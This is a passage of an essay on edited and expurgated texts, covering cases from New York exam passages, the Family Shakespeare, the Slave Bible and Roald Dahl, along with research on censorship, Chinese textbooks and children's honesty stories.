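Two days after the *Times* story, New York's education commissioner, Richard Mills, announced that the state's exams would no longer alter an author's words. Brookings' *Educational Insensitivity* (2002) summarized the new rule as leaving passages unchanged except for length. Before the story appeared, an official had promised that future exams would use ellipses. Ellipses would have revealed the cuts in Chekhov but not the replacement of "fat" with "heavy".

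Heifetz then obtained the August 2002 exam. Language Hat's *Censorship in New York State* and Education Weak (2003), two blogs that discussed a later *Times* column, describe what she found. The exam used a passage from a documentary about an epidemic that killed half a million Americans. The state had merged about a dozen speakers into one, left out some of the most harrowing accounts, and named the wrong narrator. Schwartz, writing for booksellers, quotes the department's defence that the result was "acceptable" and that the last two paragraphs "were a summary". The new rule allowed the state to shorten passages but not to merge speakers. Chalkbeat's *State's promise to bar edited test passages repeats 2002 vow* (2012) pointed out that in 2012 the state was again promising to leave passages alone.

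When an editor declares a cut, some readers will go straight to the missing part, a risk Byron joked about. But readers also know what kind of text they have and can look elsewhere for the rest. When readers discover a cut for themselves, they can't tell how many others there are. After finding a second altered passage, Heifetz asked, "If there were two, could there be more?" and checked three years of exams. Donna Kemp, a teacher who headed the state's association of English teachers, told Zehr that she was "really disillusioned" and wondered in what other ways she couldn't trust the test.

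A boy reading the Delphin Martial could see which poems the editor had moved, and had no particular reason to doubt the others. By the summer of 2002, New York teachers could reasonably doubt every passage on the state's old exams, even the four poems and one short story that had been printed word for word.

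## What the edited editions achieved

New York's test makers wanted passages that would upset nobody. Editors of whole books usually hoped for more, and their editions could succeed in four ways: by reaching people who would otherwise never have read the author, by keeping the author in schools that would otherwise drop him, by changing what readers believed, or by changing how they behaved. An edition can easily do one of these without the others. For example, a girl who grew up on the *Family Shakespeare* might love the plays all her life and be no more virtuous than a cousin who read the full text.

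There is a fair amount of evidence about readers and schools, less about beliefs, and very little about conduct.

### Reviewers and buyers of the *Family Shakespeare*

The *Monthly Review*'s critic welcomed Henrietta Bowdler's 1807 edition of Shakespeare, writing that "such a castrated version of his plays has long been desirable". The critic of the *Christian Observer* was appalled, according to the notes on Perrin's history at Whiki. He wanted much more cut, and he didn't think people should read Shakespeare at all. John Bowdler, a younger member of the family, replied under a pen name, defending both the theatre and expurgation.

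Thomas Bowdler's larger edition also drew complaints that it cut too much and that it cut too little. By 1820 the *Monthly Review* had turned against the project. Its critic quoted the old saying that "the nicest person has the nastiest ideas" ("nice" could then mean fastidious) and could not see the indecency in many of the phrases Thomas had removed. Two years later the clergyman John Rogers Pitman objected that Thomas had altered the plays badly and still not purified them enough. Skinner thinks Pitman's social standing gave his disapproval considerable weight. Pitman also had a commercial reason to find fault, because he was publishing a Shakespeare for schools that year.

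The edition sold slowly for its first three years. Then two leading magazines published opposing reviews of it. In February 1821 *Blackwood's* called it "that piece of prudery in pasteboard". In October Francis Jeffrey praised it in the *Edinburgh Review*, in a passage that First Things' *Bowdlerized Shakespeare* reprints at length. Jeffrey described the distress of a father, brother or suitor who, reading aloud, sees an indecent line too late to avoid it. He was glad that Bowdler had made this impossible, and concluded that publishers should stop printing "what cannot be spoken, and ought not to have been written". Longmans, the publisher, printed an extract from the review in later editions to help sales.

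Sources disagree widely about how many editions followed. World Wide Words' *Bowdlerise* counts five by the 1860s, which must be too low, because a Swansea University database lists a ninth edition from 1847. Senate House Library counts fifty by 1900. However, Perrin found that only 15,250 sets had been printed when Longmans placed its last order in June 1900. Fifty editions would average about 300 sets each, which is very few for a popular book. The higher count probably includes reprints and versions from other publishers, such as the illustrated rival that Griffin of Glasgow published once the copyright expired in 1860.

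The number of sets is a better guide to the readership. The 15,250 sets average about 186 a year over the 82 years from 1818, which is a respectable but not sensational sale. The figure leaves out Griffin's version and the single plays that Longmans sold to schools. It may also leave out an issue in shilling parts, which a magazine notice of 1861, digitized by NCSE, recommended for "the bookshelves of all classes". The same notice warned that each part cost more and contained less than its equivalent in a rival edition by Chambers.

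### Did it bring Shakespeare to new readers?

Defenders of the Bowdlers can argue that the edition brought Shakespeare to women and children who would otherwise not have read or heard him. More people could read by then, including servants and barbers, and Skinner shows that reading plays aloud at home had become a popular pastime. A whole household could use one set for decades, so the audience was larger than the number of buyers.

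Sales alone cannot show how many of these people were new to Shakespeare, and some evidence suggests that they were not. Jeffrey addressed his praise to people who remembered being embarrassed by Shakespeare in company, so they had evidently been reading him already. Families could also avoid this embarrassment without an edited text. In Jane Austen's *Mansfield Park* (1814), Henry Crawford reads *Henry VIII* aloud and jumps from one good speech to the next. Skinner notes that such a reader could leave out anything he thought might offend, as the Bowdlers' own father had done. In a family with a reader like that, the new edition saved effort but did not bring Shakespeare to anyone new.

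It probably helped most in homes without a quick-witted reader, and with young people who wanted to read alone. Nobody counted either group.

Thomas's other big project, an expurgated Gibbon, sold less well than his Shakespeare. Perrin's explanation is that people bought expurgated books mainly to read aloud. This is plausible, although a long history of Rome would probably have sold fewer copies than Shakespeare anyway.

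Editors of the Bible tried several methods in the same period, with very different results. In 1796 Beilby Porteus, the Bishop of London, lent his name to a Bible that kept the whole text and graded the chapters. A starred 1 marked the words of Christ, a plain 1 marked other spiritual or practical chapters, and a 2 marked history that did not merit much meditation. Other chapters had no mark. It sold well and had its own society. In 1828 William Alexander, a Quaker printer, used a similar grading but physically separated the passages for family reading from those for private reading. He printed only six of the twenty parts he had planned. Buyers may have preferred a whole Bible with labels to one that was divided up, but Porteus's Bible also had a bishop's authority behind it and was the only one of its kind approved for reading in churches.

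### Staying in the classroom

The case for expurgation is stronger in schools, because a school can refuse to teach a book. The Jesuits who taught from a purged Martial would hardly have given boys the complete epigrams. Without some kind of selection, they probably would not have taught Martial at all, and later pupils would have had less reason to learn that he existed.

Shakespeare's case is less clear. Pitman's 1822 selection was for schools, and in 1849 John Hows, a professor at Columbia in New York, published what Perrin identified as the first expurgated Shakespeare in America. Longmans began selling its single plays to schools in 1864, so there was probably some demand from teachers. The editors of the New Hudson Shakespeare, an American series, were still cutting passages without saying so in 1909.

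Perrin dated the end of the *Family Shakespeare* to about 1925. By 1940 publishers were restoring the missing passages, and schools went on teaching the plays. Shakespeare clearly did not need expurgation to stay in twentieth-century classrooms, but by then teachers and parents had become harder to shock. A Victorian headmaster with only a complete text might have chosen an inoffensive play, read out extracts or taught Milton instead.

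By then the Bowdlers' name had become an insult. World Wide Words traces the verb "bowdlerise" to 1836, eleven years after Thomas's death, when General Perronet Thompson used it in a published letter. The edition stayed in print for more than sixty years after that, so writers' ridicule evidently did not stop parents and schools from buying it.

### The Famous Five and Roald Dahl

Modern publishers have found it harder to replace a familiar text. In 2010 Hodder modernized the language of Enid Blyton's Famous Five books, adventure stories from the 1940s to the 1960s. "Mother and father" became "mum and dad", a "school tunic" became a "uniform", and an "awful swotter" became a "bookworm". The plots stayed the same. Hodder hoped the stories would seem less dated to children, but the new versions did not prove popular, so in 2016 it went back to Blyton's wording.

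Most of these changes concerned old-fashioned speech and had little to do with morals. The failure is still informative, because Hodder made the changes to win readers and they apparently did not. One possible reason is that adults buy most children's books, and many wanted the words they remembered.

Puffin's changes to Roald Dahl's books were more plainly moral. In February 2023 the *Telegraph* found hundreds of them. Puffin had made them over about three years with the help of sensitivity readers, who check a text for wording that may offend. "Fat" became "enormous" or "large". A face "white with horror" became "agog with horror", although the original phrase had nothing to do with race. In *Fantastic Mr Fox*, someone "hopping about like a dervish" now hopped "like a frog". The smallest fox became female and sniffed a bottle of cider without drinking from it.

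A few edits changed events in the story. Willy Wonka, the owner of the chocolate factory, originally says he tested a hair-growing toffee on one of his workers, an Oompa-Loompa, who sprouted a huge beard. In the new version he tests it on himself. This makes him a kinder employer but also weakens one of the hints that he is careless with other people.

Writers, politicians and many readers objected to the edits. Dahl's publishers in the United States, France and the Netherlands declined to adopt them. Within days Puffin announced that it would sell the older texts as a "Classic Collection" alongside the new ones. Some people who already owned the e-books found that their copies had been updated automatically.

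Dahl had made a larger change himself in 1973, when he rewrote the Oompa-Loompas as white after critics compared them to African slaves. The version of *Charlie and the Chocolate Factory* that readers defended as the original fifty years later was almost certainly a revised one. An author's own revision can become the standard text, especially when few readers remember the earlier version.

The two episodes show how adults react when a publisher changes a book they know. They reveal little about children, who often first read the story in whichever version an adult buys. With both versions of Dahl on sale, a publisher can see which one parents choose, but not whether a child who reads "enormous" treats a fat classmate any better.

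### A Bible for enslaved readers

Hodder and Puffin had to satisfy customers who could buy another copy, but a Bible printed in London in 1807, the year of the Bowdlers' first edition, was edited for people with almost no choice. Its title began *Select Parts of the Holy Bible* and named enslaved people in the British West Indies as the intended readers, and it is now usually called the Slave Bible. Smithsonian Magazine reports that it was printed for the Society for the Conversion of Negro Slaves, whose missionaries wanted to teach enslaved Africans to read.

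The Slave Bible contains 232 of the 1,189 chapters in a standard Protestant Bible, Anthony Schmidt, a curator at the Museum of the Bible in Washington, told an interviewer, according to Essence's *Abridged 'Slave' Bible Left Out Verses That Could Inspire Rebellion*. It omits about 90 percent of the Old Testament and about half of the New. These figures are roughly consistent, since a tenth of the Old Testament's 929 chapters plus half of the New Testament's 260 is about 223.

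The editors kept passages that could support slavery and cut passages that could offer hope of freedom. Schmidt told CBN News that the book begins with the creation and then jumps to Joseph, whose brothers sell him into slavery and who ends up better off for it. The book omits the Israelites' later escape from slavery in Egypt and all of Revelation, with its promise of a new world. *Museum displays Slave Bible that leaves out freedom* (Baptist Standard, 2018) gives examples from Paul's letters. The editors kept "Servants be obedient to them that are your masters" but cut the verse in Galatians that says there is "neither bond nor free".

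The editors only removed text. A catalogue note to the scanned *Select parts of the Holy Bible* describes it as the King James version with no extra material. Every sentence in the book was therefore authentic, but the selection reversed the emphasis of the Bible's most famous story about slaves. A reader with no other Bible could not have detected this from the wording.

Historians do not know who decided what to remove. Becky Little, writing for History.com, suggests that planters, who distrusted missionaries, may have insisted on a safe selection, or that some missionaries may themselves have believed enslaved people should learn only passages that supported their enslavement. Hurlbert (2023), in *The Slave Bible*, also treats it as an open question whether the editors intended the book for slavery or for salvation. Both motives could have been present, since a missionary who wanted to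 save souls still needed a planter's permission to enter the estate.

Very little is known about the book's effect. Its contents are good evidence of what the editors feared, but not of how readers responded. Only three copies are known to exist, two in Britain and one in the United States, but that is weak evidence of how many people used it. Many enslaved people could not read, so they would have heard the text from a missionary, who might have added stories from memory or left out still more. A historian would need to compare estates that used this Bible with similar estates that used a complete one or none to judge whether the cuts made anyone more obedient.

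### China's new politics textbooks

Researchers have made this kind of comparison for a modern textbook. Between 2004 and 2010 the Chinese government replaced its high school politics textbooks, with the stated aim of giving students a "correct worldview". Some provinces switched years before others. Within a province, students who entered high school in the year of the switch used the new books for three years, while those who had entered a year earlier kept the old ones.

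Cantoni, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Curriculum and Ideology*, surveyed nearly 2,000 undergraduates at Peking University who had come from 29 provinces. They could not simply compare users of the old and new books, because the second group was younger and more of them came from provinces that had switched early. They therefore used a method called difference in differences. Suppose that trust in officials rises by three points from one year group to the next in a province that changes its books, and by one point in a province that does not. The estimated effect of the books is the difference, two points. With many provinces and year groups, the model is

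y = γ_c + δ_p + βN + ε

where y is a student's answer, γ_c is whatever was common to the student's year group c, and δ_p whatever was common to province p. N is 1 for students who had the new books and 0 for the others, and ε covers individual differences. The number of interest is β, the effect of the new books.

The new textbooks explained how the government obeys the law, described China's elections and warned against leaving an economy to the market alone. The word "election" appeared twice in the old books and 120 times in the new ones. Students who had used the new books trusted officials more, thought bribery was less common and China more democratic, and were more sceptical of free markets. On these subjects, attitudes moved by about 10 to 20 percent of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely the students' answers varied), which is a modest shift for any one student.

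Cantoni and colleagues also calculated persuasion rates, which are the rise in the share of people who hold a view, divided by the share who would not have held it otherwise. If 50 percent of students would have doubted a claim and the books reduced this to 46 percent, the rate would be 4/50, or 8 percent. The median rate across all their questions was 8 percent, the top of the 3 to 8 percent range that earlier research estimated for the American television channel Fox News.

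The books did not achieve all their aims. They had no clear effect on national or ethnic identity, and students' support for protecting the environment fell slightly, though this could have been chance.

Three findings give good reason to doubt that students were giving the answers they had learned for exams. Their answers about trust were spread over the whole scale. Their trust in banks, charities and foreign investors did not change. Science students, for whom the politics exam mattered much less, showed similar effects on most topics.

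The main weakness is the sample. All the students attended one elite university, and only 18.6 percent of its undergraduates responded. A follow-up survey on paper reached 347 students who had not answered the first time, and the effects among them had the same direction in eight of twelve groups of questions. Students elsewhere might have absorbed less of the textbook, or might have been easier to persuade, since Peking University has a reputation for liberal and critical views.

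There was less evidence that the new books changed conduct. Students who used them were less likely to have invested in stocks or bonds, which fits their doubts about markets. They were not clearly more likely to vote, join political groups or work with classmates from ethnic minorities. Students had few chances to take part in politics, so the researchers used a survey of older Chinese adults, in which those who trusted local officials more were less likely to have joined a protest. From this they estimated that the new books might make students 15 to 20 percent less likely to protest or refuse to pay taxes. The estimate assumes that trust itself keeps people from protesting, but people who dislike conflict may be both more trusting and less likely to protest.

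The result is encouraging for moral editors but limited, because the government's changes had advantages that a storybook with a few softened passages lacks. The government added whole sections, had students study them for three years and tested students on them in the exam that decides university entrance.

### Printers and scholars under the Index

Catholic censorship was a much larger intervention than any school edition, and economists have measured its effects on writers and printers. The results cover banned books as well as corrected ones, so they concern censorship in general more than expurgation.

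Becker, Pino and Vidal-Robert (2021), in *Freedom of the Press?*, examined whether printers obeyed the sixteenth-century lists. They matched the listed authors with a catalogue of almost every known book printed in Europe up to 1650, then compared listed and unlisted authors in the same cities before and after each list appeared. Before the University of Paris issued its first list in 1544, an author who would be on it had a 2.3 percent chance of being printed in any given decade in any given city within 500 kilometres of Paris. Afterwards, the chance fell by 1.5 percentage points, or about two-thirds, relative to other authors. Around Venice, it fell by about three-quarters after the city's list of 1549.

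The results for Rome were mixed, and printers in Spain had rarely printed the listed authors even before the first list. The main weakness is that Becker and colleagues treated every listed author as completely banned, although the Church had condemned only certain works by about a third of them. The study therefore cannot show whether an author fared better when the censors corrected a book than when they banned it.

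Comino, Galasso and Graziano (2021), in *Censorship, industry structure, and creativity*, followed 27 Venetian publishers from 1537 to 1587. After Pope Paul IV's Index of 1559, the output of publishers who had printed many books that the Church later banned fell by about 50 percent relative to those who had printed few. A second comparison, with prominent German and Swiss publishers whom Rome could barely reach, showed that only about half of this gap came from the first group printing less. The rest came from their Venetian rivals printing more. The sample is small, and the 50 percent figure measures a gap between competitors, so it does not mean that Venice printed half as many books.

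The exposed firms also became more cautious. They printed less literature in Italian and fewer living authors, even those the Church had never listed. A publisher who has lost money on one banned poet may avoid other poets, regardless of what they write.

Blasutto and de la Croix (2023), in *Catholic Censorship and the Demise of Knowledge Production in Early Modern Italy*, estimated how much censorship harmed scholarship in the long term. They listed the members of Italian universities and academies from 1400 to 1750 and counted each one's publications in modern library catalogues. The median fell from 93 publications for scholars of 1470–1539 to 27 for those of 1680–1749. At first the censors mostly targeted the best-published scholars, but the gap in publications between censored scholars and the rest narrowed over time, which fits the idea that talented people moved to safer subjects.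 Michelangelo Ricci, for instance, began as a capable mathematician and became an authority on Church law.

Blasutto and de la Croix built a mathematical model to estimate what would have happened without censorship. Each generation of authors in the model learns from the books it can find, and printers choose between books that conform to Church doctrine and books that do not. The model fits the Italian data best if the Church removed 18 percent of the nonconforming books. Without censorship, the average logarithm of a scholar's publications in the last period would have been 43 percent higher (6.0 instead of 4.2), which means about six times as many publications for a typical scholar (e^1.8 ≈ 6). About half of the loss came from missing books and half from people choosing safer work.

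Different versions of the model gave figures between 27 and 59 percent. The weakness is that the Italy without censorship is simulated. When Blasutto and de la Croix set censorship to zero and lowered the starting level of knowledge, the model roughly reproduced the growth of publications in Britain, which is encouraging. But Britain differed from Italy in many other ways, and a sixfold loss is a large effect to attribute to removing fewer than one in five nonconforming books.

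These studies give fairly good evidence that censors changed the conduct of printers and authors, who risked their income and sometimes their freedom. None of the three studies measured whether Italian readers became more devout or better behaved.

### The missing comparison

The usual way to measure an edited book's effect is to compare its readers with similar readers of the full text, because nobody can observe how the same reader would have turned out with each version. The historical evidence almost never includes such a comparison group.

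The effect of the *Family Shakespeare* also depended on what a family would have done without it. In 1820 they might have read the complete plays, listened to a father who skipped the rude parts, or gone without Shakespeare. The edition could have protected children in the first case, changed almost nothing in the second, and given them thirty-six plays in the third. The sales figures don't distinguish between these cases.

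Cantoni and colleagues came closest to a proper comparison, because a student's province and year of entry determined which textbook the student used. But both groups read government-approved textbooks, so the study measures the effect of replacing one with the other. It cannot show how either group would have differed from students who had read uncensored accounts of the same elections and markets.

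A direct test of the Bowdlers' work would have been simple to design. Longmans could have taken a few hundred families, randomly given half of them Thomas's edition and half a complete Shakespeare, and asked about the children ten years later. Psychologists have since run similar trials, but they used single short stories and observed the children's behaviour within minutes.

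## Whether an edited example still persuades

Psychologists have tested moral stories by reading different versions to different children and then watching what the children do. The best-known experiment used the story of George Washington and the cherry tree, and in its second part the researchers changed the ending.

In the story, young George Washington chops down his father's favourite cherry tree. He admits it when his father confronts him, and his father praises his honesty. Mason Weems, a clergyman and travelling bookseller, made the story up for his popular biography of Washington, and generations of children have learned from it to tell the truth.

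### The peeking game

*Can Classic Moral Stories Promote Honesty in Children?* (Lee, Talwar and colleagues, 2014) reports an experiment with 268 children aged 3 to 7 in two Canadian cities. Each child sat facing away from a table and guessed which toys were on it from their sounds. The first two were easy, such as a duck that quacked. For the last toy, the experimenter played music from a greeting card, which gave no clue. She said she had left a storybook in her car, told the child not to peek, and left for a minute while hidden cameras filmed. About three-quarters of the children peeked.

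When she returned, she covered the toy and read the child one story. Some children heard about Washington, some *Pinocchio*, whose hero's nose grows when he lies, and some *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, in which a wolf eats a boy whom nobody believes any more. A control group heard *The Tortoise and the Hare*, which has nothing to do with lying. The experimenter then asked whether it was OK to tell lies, asked the child to tell the truth, and asked whether the child had peeked. The main result concerns the 198 children who had peeked, since the others had nothing to confess.

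Lee and colleagues expected all three moral stories to help, but only the Washington story clearly did. After that story, the odds of confessing (the number of peekers who confessed divided by the number who lied) were 3.13 times as high as in the control group, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.42 to 6.92.

An odds ratio can make a change sound larger than it is. *Moral Stories Can Promote Honesty in Chinese Young Children* (Sai, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 30 percent of the peekers confessed after the tortoise story and 50 percent after the Washington story, in which George is praised for his honesty. Lee and colleagues themselves call the effect modest.

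### Whether the story or the request did the work

The experimenter's last request may explain part of the result, because it gave only the Washington group an example to follow. She told children who had heard about Washington that she wanted them to be like him. She told the other two groups that she did not want them to be like Pinocchio or the boy who cried wolf.

*An assessment of when moral stories promote children's honesty* (Ding, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) reports a study of 383 children aged 3 to 6. Stories about the rewards of telling the truth made children more honest only when the experimenter encouraged them to be like the main character. Young children may understand a story but not connect it to their own situation until an adult helps them.

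Sai and colleagues got a different result without any such request. They tested 108 children aged 5 and 6 at a kindergarten in eastern China, all of whom peeked. In one story, a boy named Guo Moruo confesses to picking his uncle's flowers, and his uncle praises him. In another, Sima Guang lies to his father about how he found a way to peel walnuts, and his father punishes him. The control story was about a man who gets up early to practise with his sword. Thirteen of the 36 children given the flower story confessed, compared with five of the 36 given the walnut story and three of the 36 given the control story.

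The groups were small, and the whole effect was ten extra confessions. The experimenter also checked that each child had understood the story, for example by asking why Sima Guang's father punished him. A question like that may draw attention to the moral much as a request to imitate someone does.

In a second study, Sai and colleagues had the experimenter say that she would be happy if the child told the truth. Among the children who peeked, 14 percent confessed when she said this without telling a story, and 37 percent confessed when she said it after the story about the flowers, almost exactly the rate for the story alone. In this kindergarten, the story seems to have encouraged confession more than the appeal did, though the children who heard only the appeal also had less time to think before they answered.

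Aydin (2024), in *Do Stories About Lying and Honesty Reduce Lie-Telling Behaviors in Children?*, told the stories before the game began. The 176 children, aged 4 and 5, attended preschools in Konya, Turkey. The lying rate was 62 percent in the group that heard no story, 50 percent after a story about the rewards of honesty, 44 percent after *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* and 28 percent after *Pinocchio*. Only the *Pinocchio* group differed clearly from the group that heard no story.

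Aydin suggests that a growing nose makes a strong impression on small children because they can picture it, and that Turkish children know *Pinocchio* especially well. Another possible explanation is that *Pinocchio* made some children more obedient, so they did not peek and had nothing to lie about. A story told before the game can affect whether a child peeks, and Aydin does not report how many children peeked in each group.

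### Changing the ending

The second experiment by Lee and colleagues is the closest to what a moral editor does. They kept the beginning of the Washington story but had George deny chopping down the tree when his father asks about it. His father finds out, takes away his axe and tells him that he is very disappointed. Sixty new children heard this version. Although the edited story makes sense and has a clear moral, the children who had peeked did not confess significantly more often than the earlier children who had heard about the tortoise.

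Lee and colleagues conclude that praising honesty works better than warning against lies, but their edit removed both George's confession and the praise for honesty. Children who have peeked may need to see how someone admits a misdeed more than they need the promise of a reward. An ending in which George confesses and loses his axe anyway would have helped separate these explanations.

The comparison has other weaknesses. Lee and colleagues tested the two endings at different times and compared each with the tortoise story instead of with the other. One ending's effect can be statistically significant and the other's not, even when the difference between them is small. They also describe the procedure as identical apart from the story. If the experimenter kept the same final request, she asked the children who heard the version in which the boy lies to his father to be like him.

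Liang, Wang and Zhou (2025), in *The Influence of Different Types of Moral Stories on Honest Behaviour*, repeated both experiments with older children, aged 7 to 11, in Ningbo, China. In the first, which had 160 participants, they classed 79 percent of the children who heard the original Washington story as honest, compared with 43 percent of those who heard about the tortoise. In the second, 50 other children heard the version in which George lies, and 60 percent of them were honest.

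That is about halfway between the tortoise story and the original. Liang and colleagues report that the edited version had no significant effect (p = 0.076, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference this large about 8 times in 100), but it seems from the figures to have kept some of the original's influence. They did not test the two endings against each other. A simple calculation from their percentages gives a p-value between about 0.03 and 0.06, depending on the method, so it is plausible but not certain that the edit weakened the story's influence.

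Liang and colleagues counted children who never peeked as honest. The story came after the peeking, so it could not have affected that part of the score. Their control group figures also differ between comparisons, which is a reason to treat the exact percentages with caution.

The best comparison of the two endings is a 2023 study from Singapore by Xiao Pan Ding and three colleagues (described by their university in *Can classic moral stories with anthropomorphized animal characters promote children's honesty?*, NUS, 2025). They tested the original story against a control version in which George chops down the tree but does not confess. Children aged 3 and 4 confessed significantly more often after the original. Among those aged 5 and 6, the choice of story made no difference. Sai and colleagues point out that many of these older children confessed even after the control story, which left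 little room for the original to do better.

*Deception and attitudes toward deception* (Butean, 2020) reports a Romanian study of 296 children aged 3 to 6 that replaced Washington with a prince. About half of the children who peeked lied about it, and neither the story in which the prince confesses nor the one in which he lies measurably changed this. The experimenter had also asked the children to be like the honest prince, which did not help either.

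The Romanian children already knew the moral. Butean also asked them about a child who accidentally drops a glass of water on the carpet, and 86 percent said this child would tell the mother. Three-quarters expected the mother to respond with punishment or something else unpleasant, while most parents thought their child would expect praise or another mild response. The children's expectations did not predict which of them lied, so the study does not support the idea that a story about a forgiving father fails with children who expect punishment.

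An editor can also improve what a character says without changing the events, but this may not persuade children. In research described in McGill University's *Experts* (2026), 127 children aged 5 to 12 judged parents in stories who said one thing about honesty and did another. The children based their judgments more on what the parents did. If an editor gives a dishonest hero a speech about truth but leaves his lies in the plot, children will probably judge him more by his lies than by the speech.

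The honesty experiments gave the most consistent results for stories in which a liar suffers for lying. The studies in Canada, Romania and China found no clear benefit from them, and only the *Pinocchio* result from Turkey suggests one. Stories in which someone confesses and earns praise worked in Canada, in both Chinese studies and with the younger children in Singapore, but not in Romania or Turkey. They raised honesty by roughly 20 to 37 percentage points in the Canadian and Chinese studies. The difference in Turkey was about 12 points, which could easily have been due to chance.

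All of these researchers measured honesty within minutes of the story, whereas the Chinese students in the textbook study had used their new books for three years. A child who breaks a window a few days after hearing about George and the cherry tree might not think of the story. Behaviorist Book Club, a website that summarizes behavioural research, concludes from a 2020 experiment that moral tales do not create steady honesty. It advises adults to reward children immediately after they admit a misdeed.

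### Animals in place of people

Authors and editors often turn the people in a moral story into animals, perhaps to make it gentler or more fun. In the Singapore study, which had more than 200 participants according to NUS's *Tails of truth* (2025), some children heard a version in which Little George was an elephant or a rat. For children aged 3 and 4, the human George worked best. The rat, which children tended to dislike, was significantly less effective than the human. The plot was the same in each version, so the edit weakened the story without creating a contradiction.

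Human characters do not always have this advantage. Russell and Cain (2022), in *The Animals in Moral Tales*, gave 179 children aged 3 to 7 a chance to donate stickers before and after a story. They made four versions of a picture book, about either sharing or being busy, with either human or animal characters. The book about humans sharing did not make children more generous than the other three did, although earlier research had found that stories with realistic characters increased generosity.

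Children in all four groups gave away more stickers after the story than before it. The increase after the books about being busy suggests that something other than a moral about sharing was responsible, such as spending time with a friendly adult or getting a second chance to donate. If Russell and Cain had tested only the book about humans sharing, they could easily have concluded that its moral had worked.

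This makes it hard to interpret broader claims about stories and kindness. In *How the Type and Context of Children's Storybook Reading Relate*, Ciesielska, Kucirkova and Thomson (2025) combined studies of storybook reading and empathy in children aged 2 to 10. Across the 17 studies in their main analysis, the average benefit was 0.72 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval 0.12 to 1.32), which is large for education research. When they separated the kinds of empathy, only helpful behaviour such as sharing showed a clear benefit, of 0.69 standard deviations. The results for understanding other people's thoughts and for recognizing emotions were too uncertain to rule out an effect of zero.

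The studies behind this average found very different effects. Ciesielska and colleagues estimate that about 97 percent of the variation in results reflected real differences rather than chance. From the spread they report, the true effect of another reading programme could plausibly lie between about −1.6 and 3 standard deviations. That range includes both serious harm and an implausibly large benefit, so the average is a poor guide to any particular book. The studies also gave too little information about the stories for the researchers to examine whether content mattered, so they could not compare a moral tale with an ordinary one, or an edited tale with its original.

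### Heroes with faults

The moral of the cherry tree story depends on George Washington having done something wrong. He damaged a tree his father loved, and if an editor cut the chopping to make him a better example, he would have nothing to confess. The same problem arises with Judah, whose story the rabbis had translated because of his public confession.

Experiments on scientific role models suggest that a hero who struggled can be more useful to students. Xiaodong Lin-Siegler and her colleagues first asked American teenagers who could become a scientist. Most gave generous answers about curiosity and hard work, but many could not imagine becoming one themselves. One said, "Even if I work hard, I will not do well." Like the Romanian children who thought that a child should own up, these students knew the approved answer but did not apply it to themselves.

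Lin-Siegler, Ahn and colleagues (2016), in *Even Einstein Struggled*, then gave 402 ninth- and tenth-grade students one of three sets of stories about Albert Einstein, Marie Curie and Michael Faraday. One set described their intellectual struggles, including mistakes in their research and how they overcame them. Another described personal hardships such as poverty. The third, which resembled the accounts in many science textbooks, described only their great discoveries.

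Students who read about either kind of struggle later did better in science than those who read only about discoveries, and the benefit was greater for students who had been doing poorly. Those who read about struggles were also far more likely to feel connected to the scientists. Almost three-quarters of the students came from low-income families, according to *Learning about struggles of famous scientists may help students succeed in science* (2016), a news report on the study. They may have had more reason than most to see themselves in a scientist who grew up poor.

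Because the experiment had no group that read nothing about scientists, it cannot show how much of the gap came from the struggle stories helping students and how much from the discovery stories discouraging them. An earlier experiment with tenth-grade physics students in Taiwan, which Lin-Siegler and colleagues describe, included students who had extra physics lessons instead of stories. Stories about the struggles of Galileo, Newton and Einstein made uninterested students more interested and helped students solve complex problems, while the extra lessons did neither.

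These results concern science marks, and Curie's failed experiments were not moral faults. The studies support keeping a hero's difficulties in a story, but they don't show whether children learn more from a hero who has lied or stolen than from one who never would.

There is also evidence that moral examples are less effective when the hero is too good to imitate. Han, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Attainable and Relevant Moral Exemplars Are More Effective than Extraordinary Exemplars*, gave undergraduates stories about people whose good deeds they could realistically copy, people whose goodness was out of reach, or stories with no moral content. Students who read about the attainable exemplars later did more voluntary service than either other group.

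In a second experiment, Han and colleagues compared stories about peers with stories about historic figures in middle school moral education classes. The programme lasted eight weeks, according to *Neuroscientific and social psychological investigation on psychological effects of stories*, a summary of Han's thesis. Afterwards, students who had discussed their peers' virtues were more likely to volunteer. The experiment measured conduct over a much longer period than the peeking game, but its design was weaker because the researchers worked with whole classes and did not assign each student at random. A class with an enthusiastic teacher might have volunteered more whichever stories it read.

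A hero can be attainable without having faults. A classmate who visits an old neighbour every Saturday may be faultless, but another student can easily do the same. Later research tried to separate how similar an exemplar is to the reader from how demanding the exemplar's conduct is. In the first study in *Which moral exemplars inspire prosociality*, by Han, Workman and colleagues, university students felt more inspired by the good deeds of a recent graduate of their own university than by those of a famous moral exemplar. *Relatable and Attainable Moral Exemplars* recommends that teachers look first for people students can relate to, and then for deeds students can manage.

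An editor therefore has more reason to keep some flaws than others. A fault that readers share, such as being afraid to own up, can make the hero's later courage seem possible for them too, while one they don't share may only make the hero seem stranger. For example, Prince Hal's joke about buying virgins, which Thomas Bowdler deleted, probably would not have helped a respectable family identify with the prince.

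### Answering the tempter

A moral story often gives a character a good argument for doing wrong. Suppose a boy finds a wallet, and his friend says the owner is rich and will never miss the money. An editor could cut the friend's argument, leave it unanswered, or have the boy reply that the money still belongs to the owner.

Persuasion researchers have compared similar choices in speeches and other messages. One-sided messages give only the arguments for their conclusion, while two-sided messages also mention opposing arguments and may or may not answer them. In 1999 the communication researcher Daniel O'Keefe combined 107 studies, which had 20,111 participants in total according to *Balanced Arguments Are More Persuasive*. Outside advertising, two-sided messages were more persuasive than one-sided ones if they answered the objections and less persuasive if they didn't. Another meta-analysis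 found the same order for the three types.

If stories work the same way, this one is most persuasive when the boy answers his friend's argument, less persuasive when the argument is cut, and least persuasive when the argument goes unanswered. An editor who judges each line separately could produce the unanswered version by accident. If the boy's reply calls the friend a damned thief, the editor might cut it but keep the friend's argument, which contains no offensive words.

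This result partly supports both Plato and Plutarch. Plutarch's method of answering a bad line with a good one seems better for readers who can follow the answer. The small children Plato worried about may not understand the answer, which effectively leaves the bad line unanswered, so omitting the line may be safer for them. An answer also gives readers a reason they can use in a new situation, and Anthropic has found that reasons matter in training models too.

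Findings about arguments may not apply to stories. The friend in the story is a character as well as a source of arguments, so readers may follow his advice because they like him or reject it because he ends up in trouble. Most people also read stories for pleasure, not to decide whether their conclusions are true.

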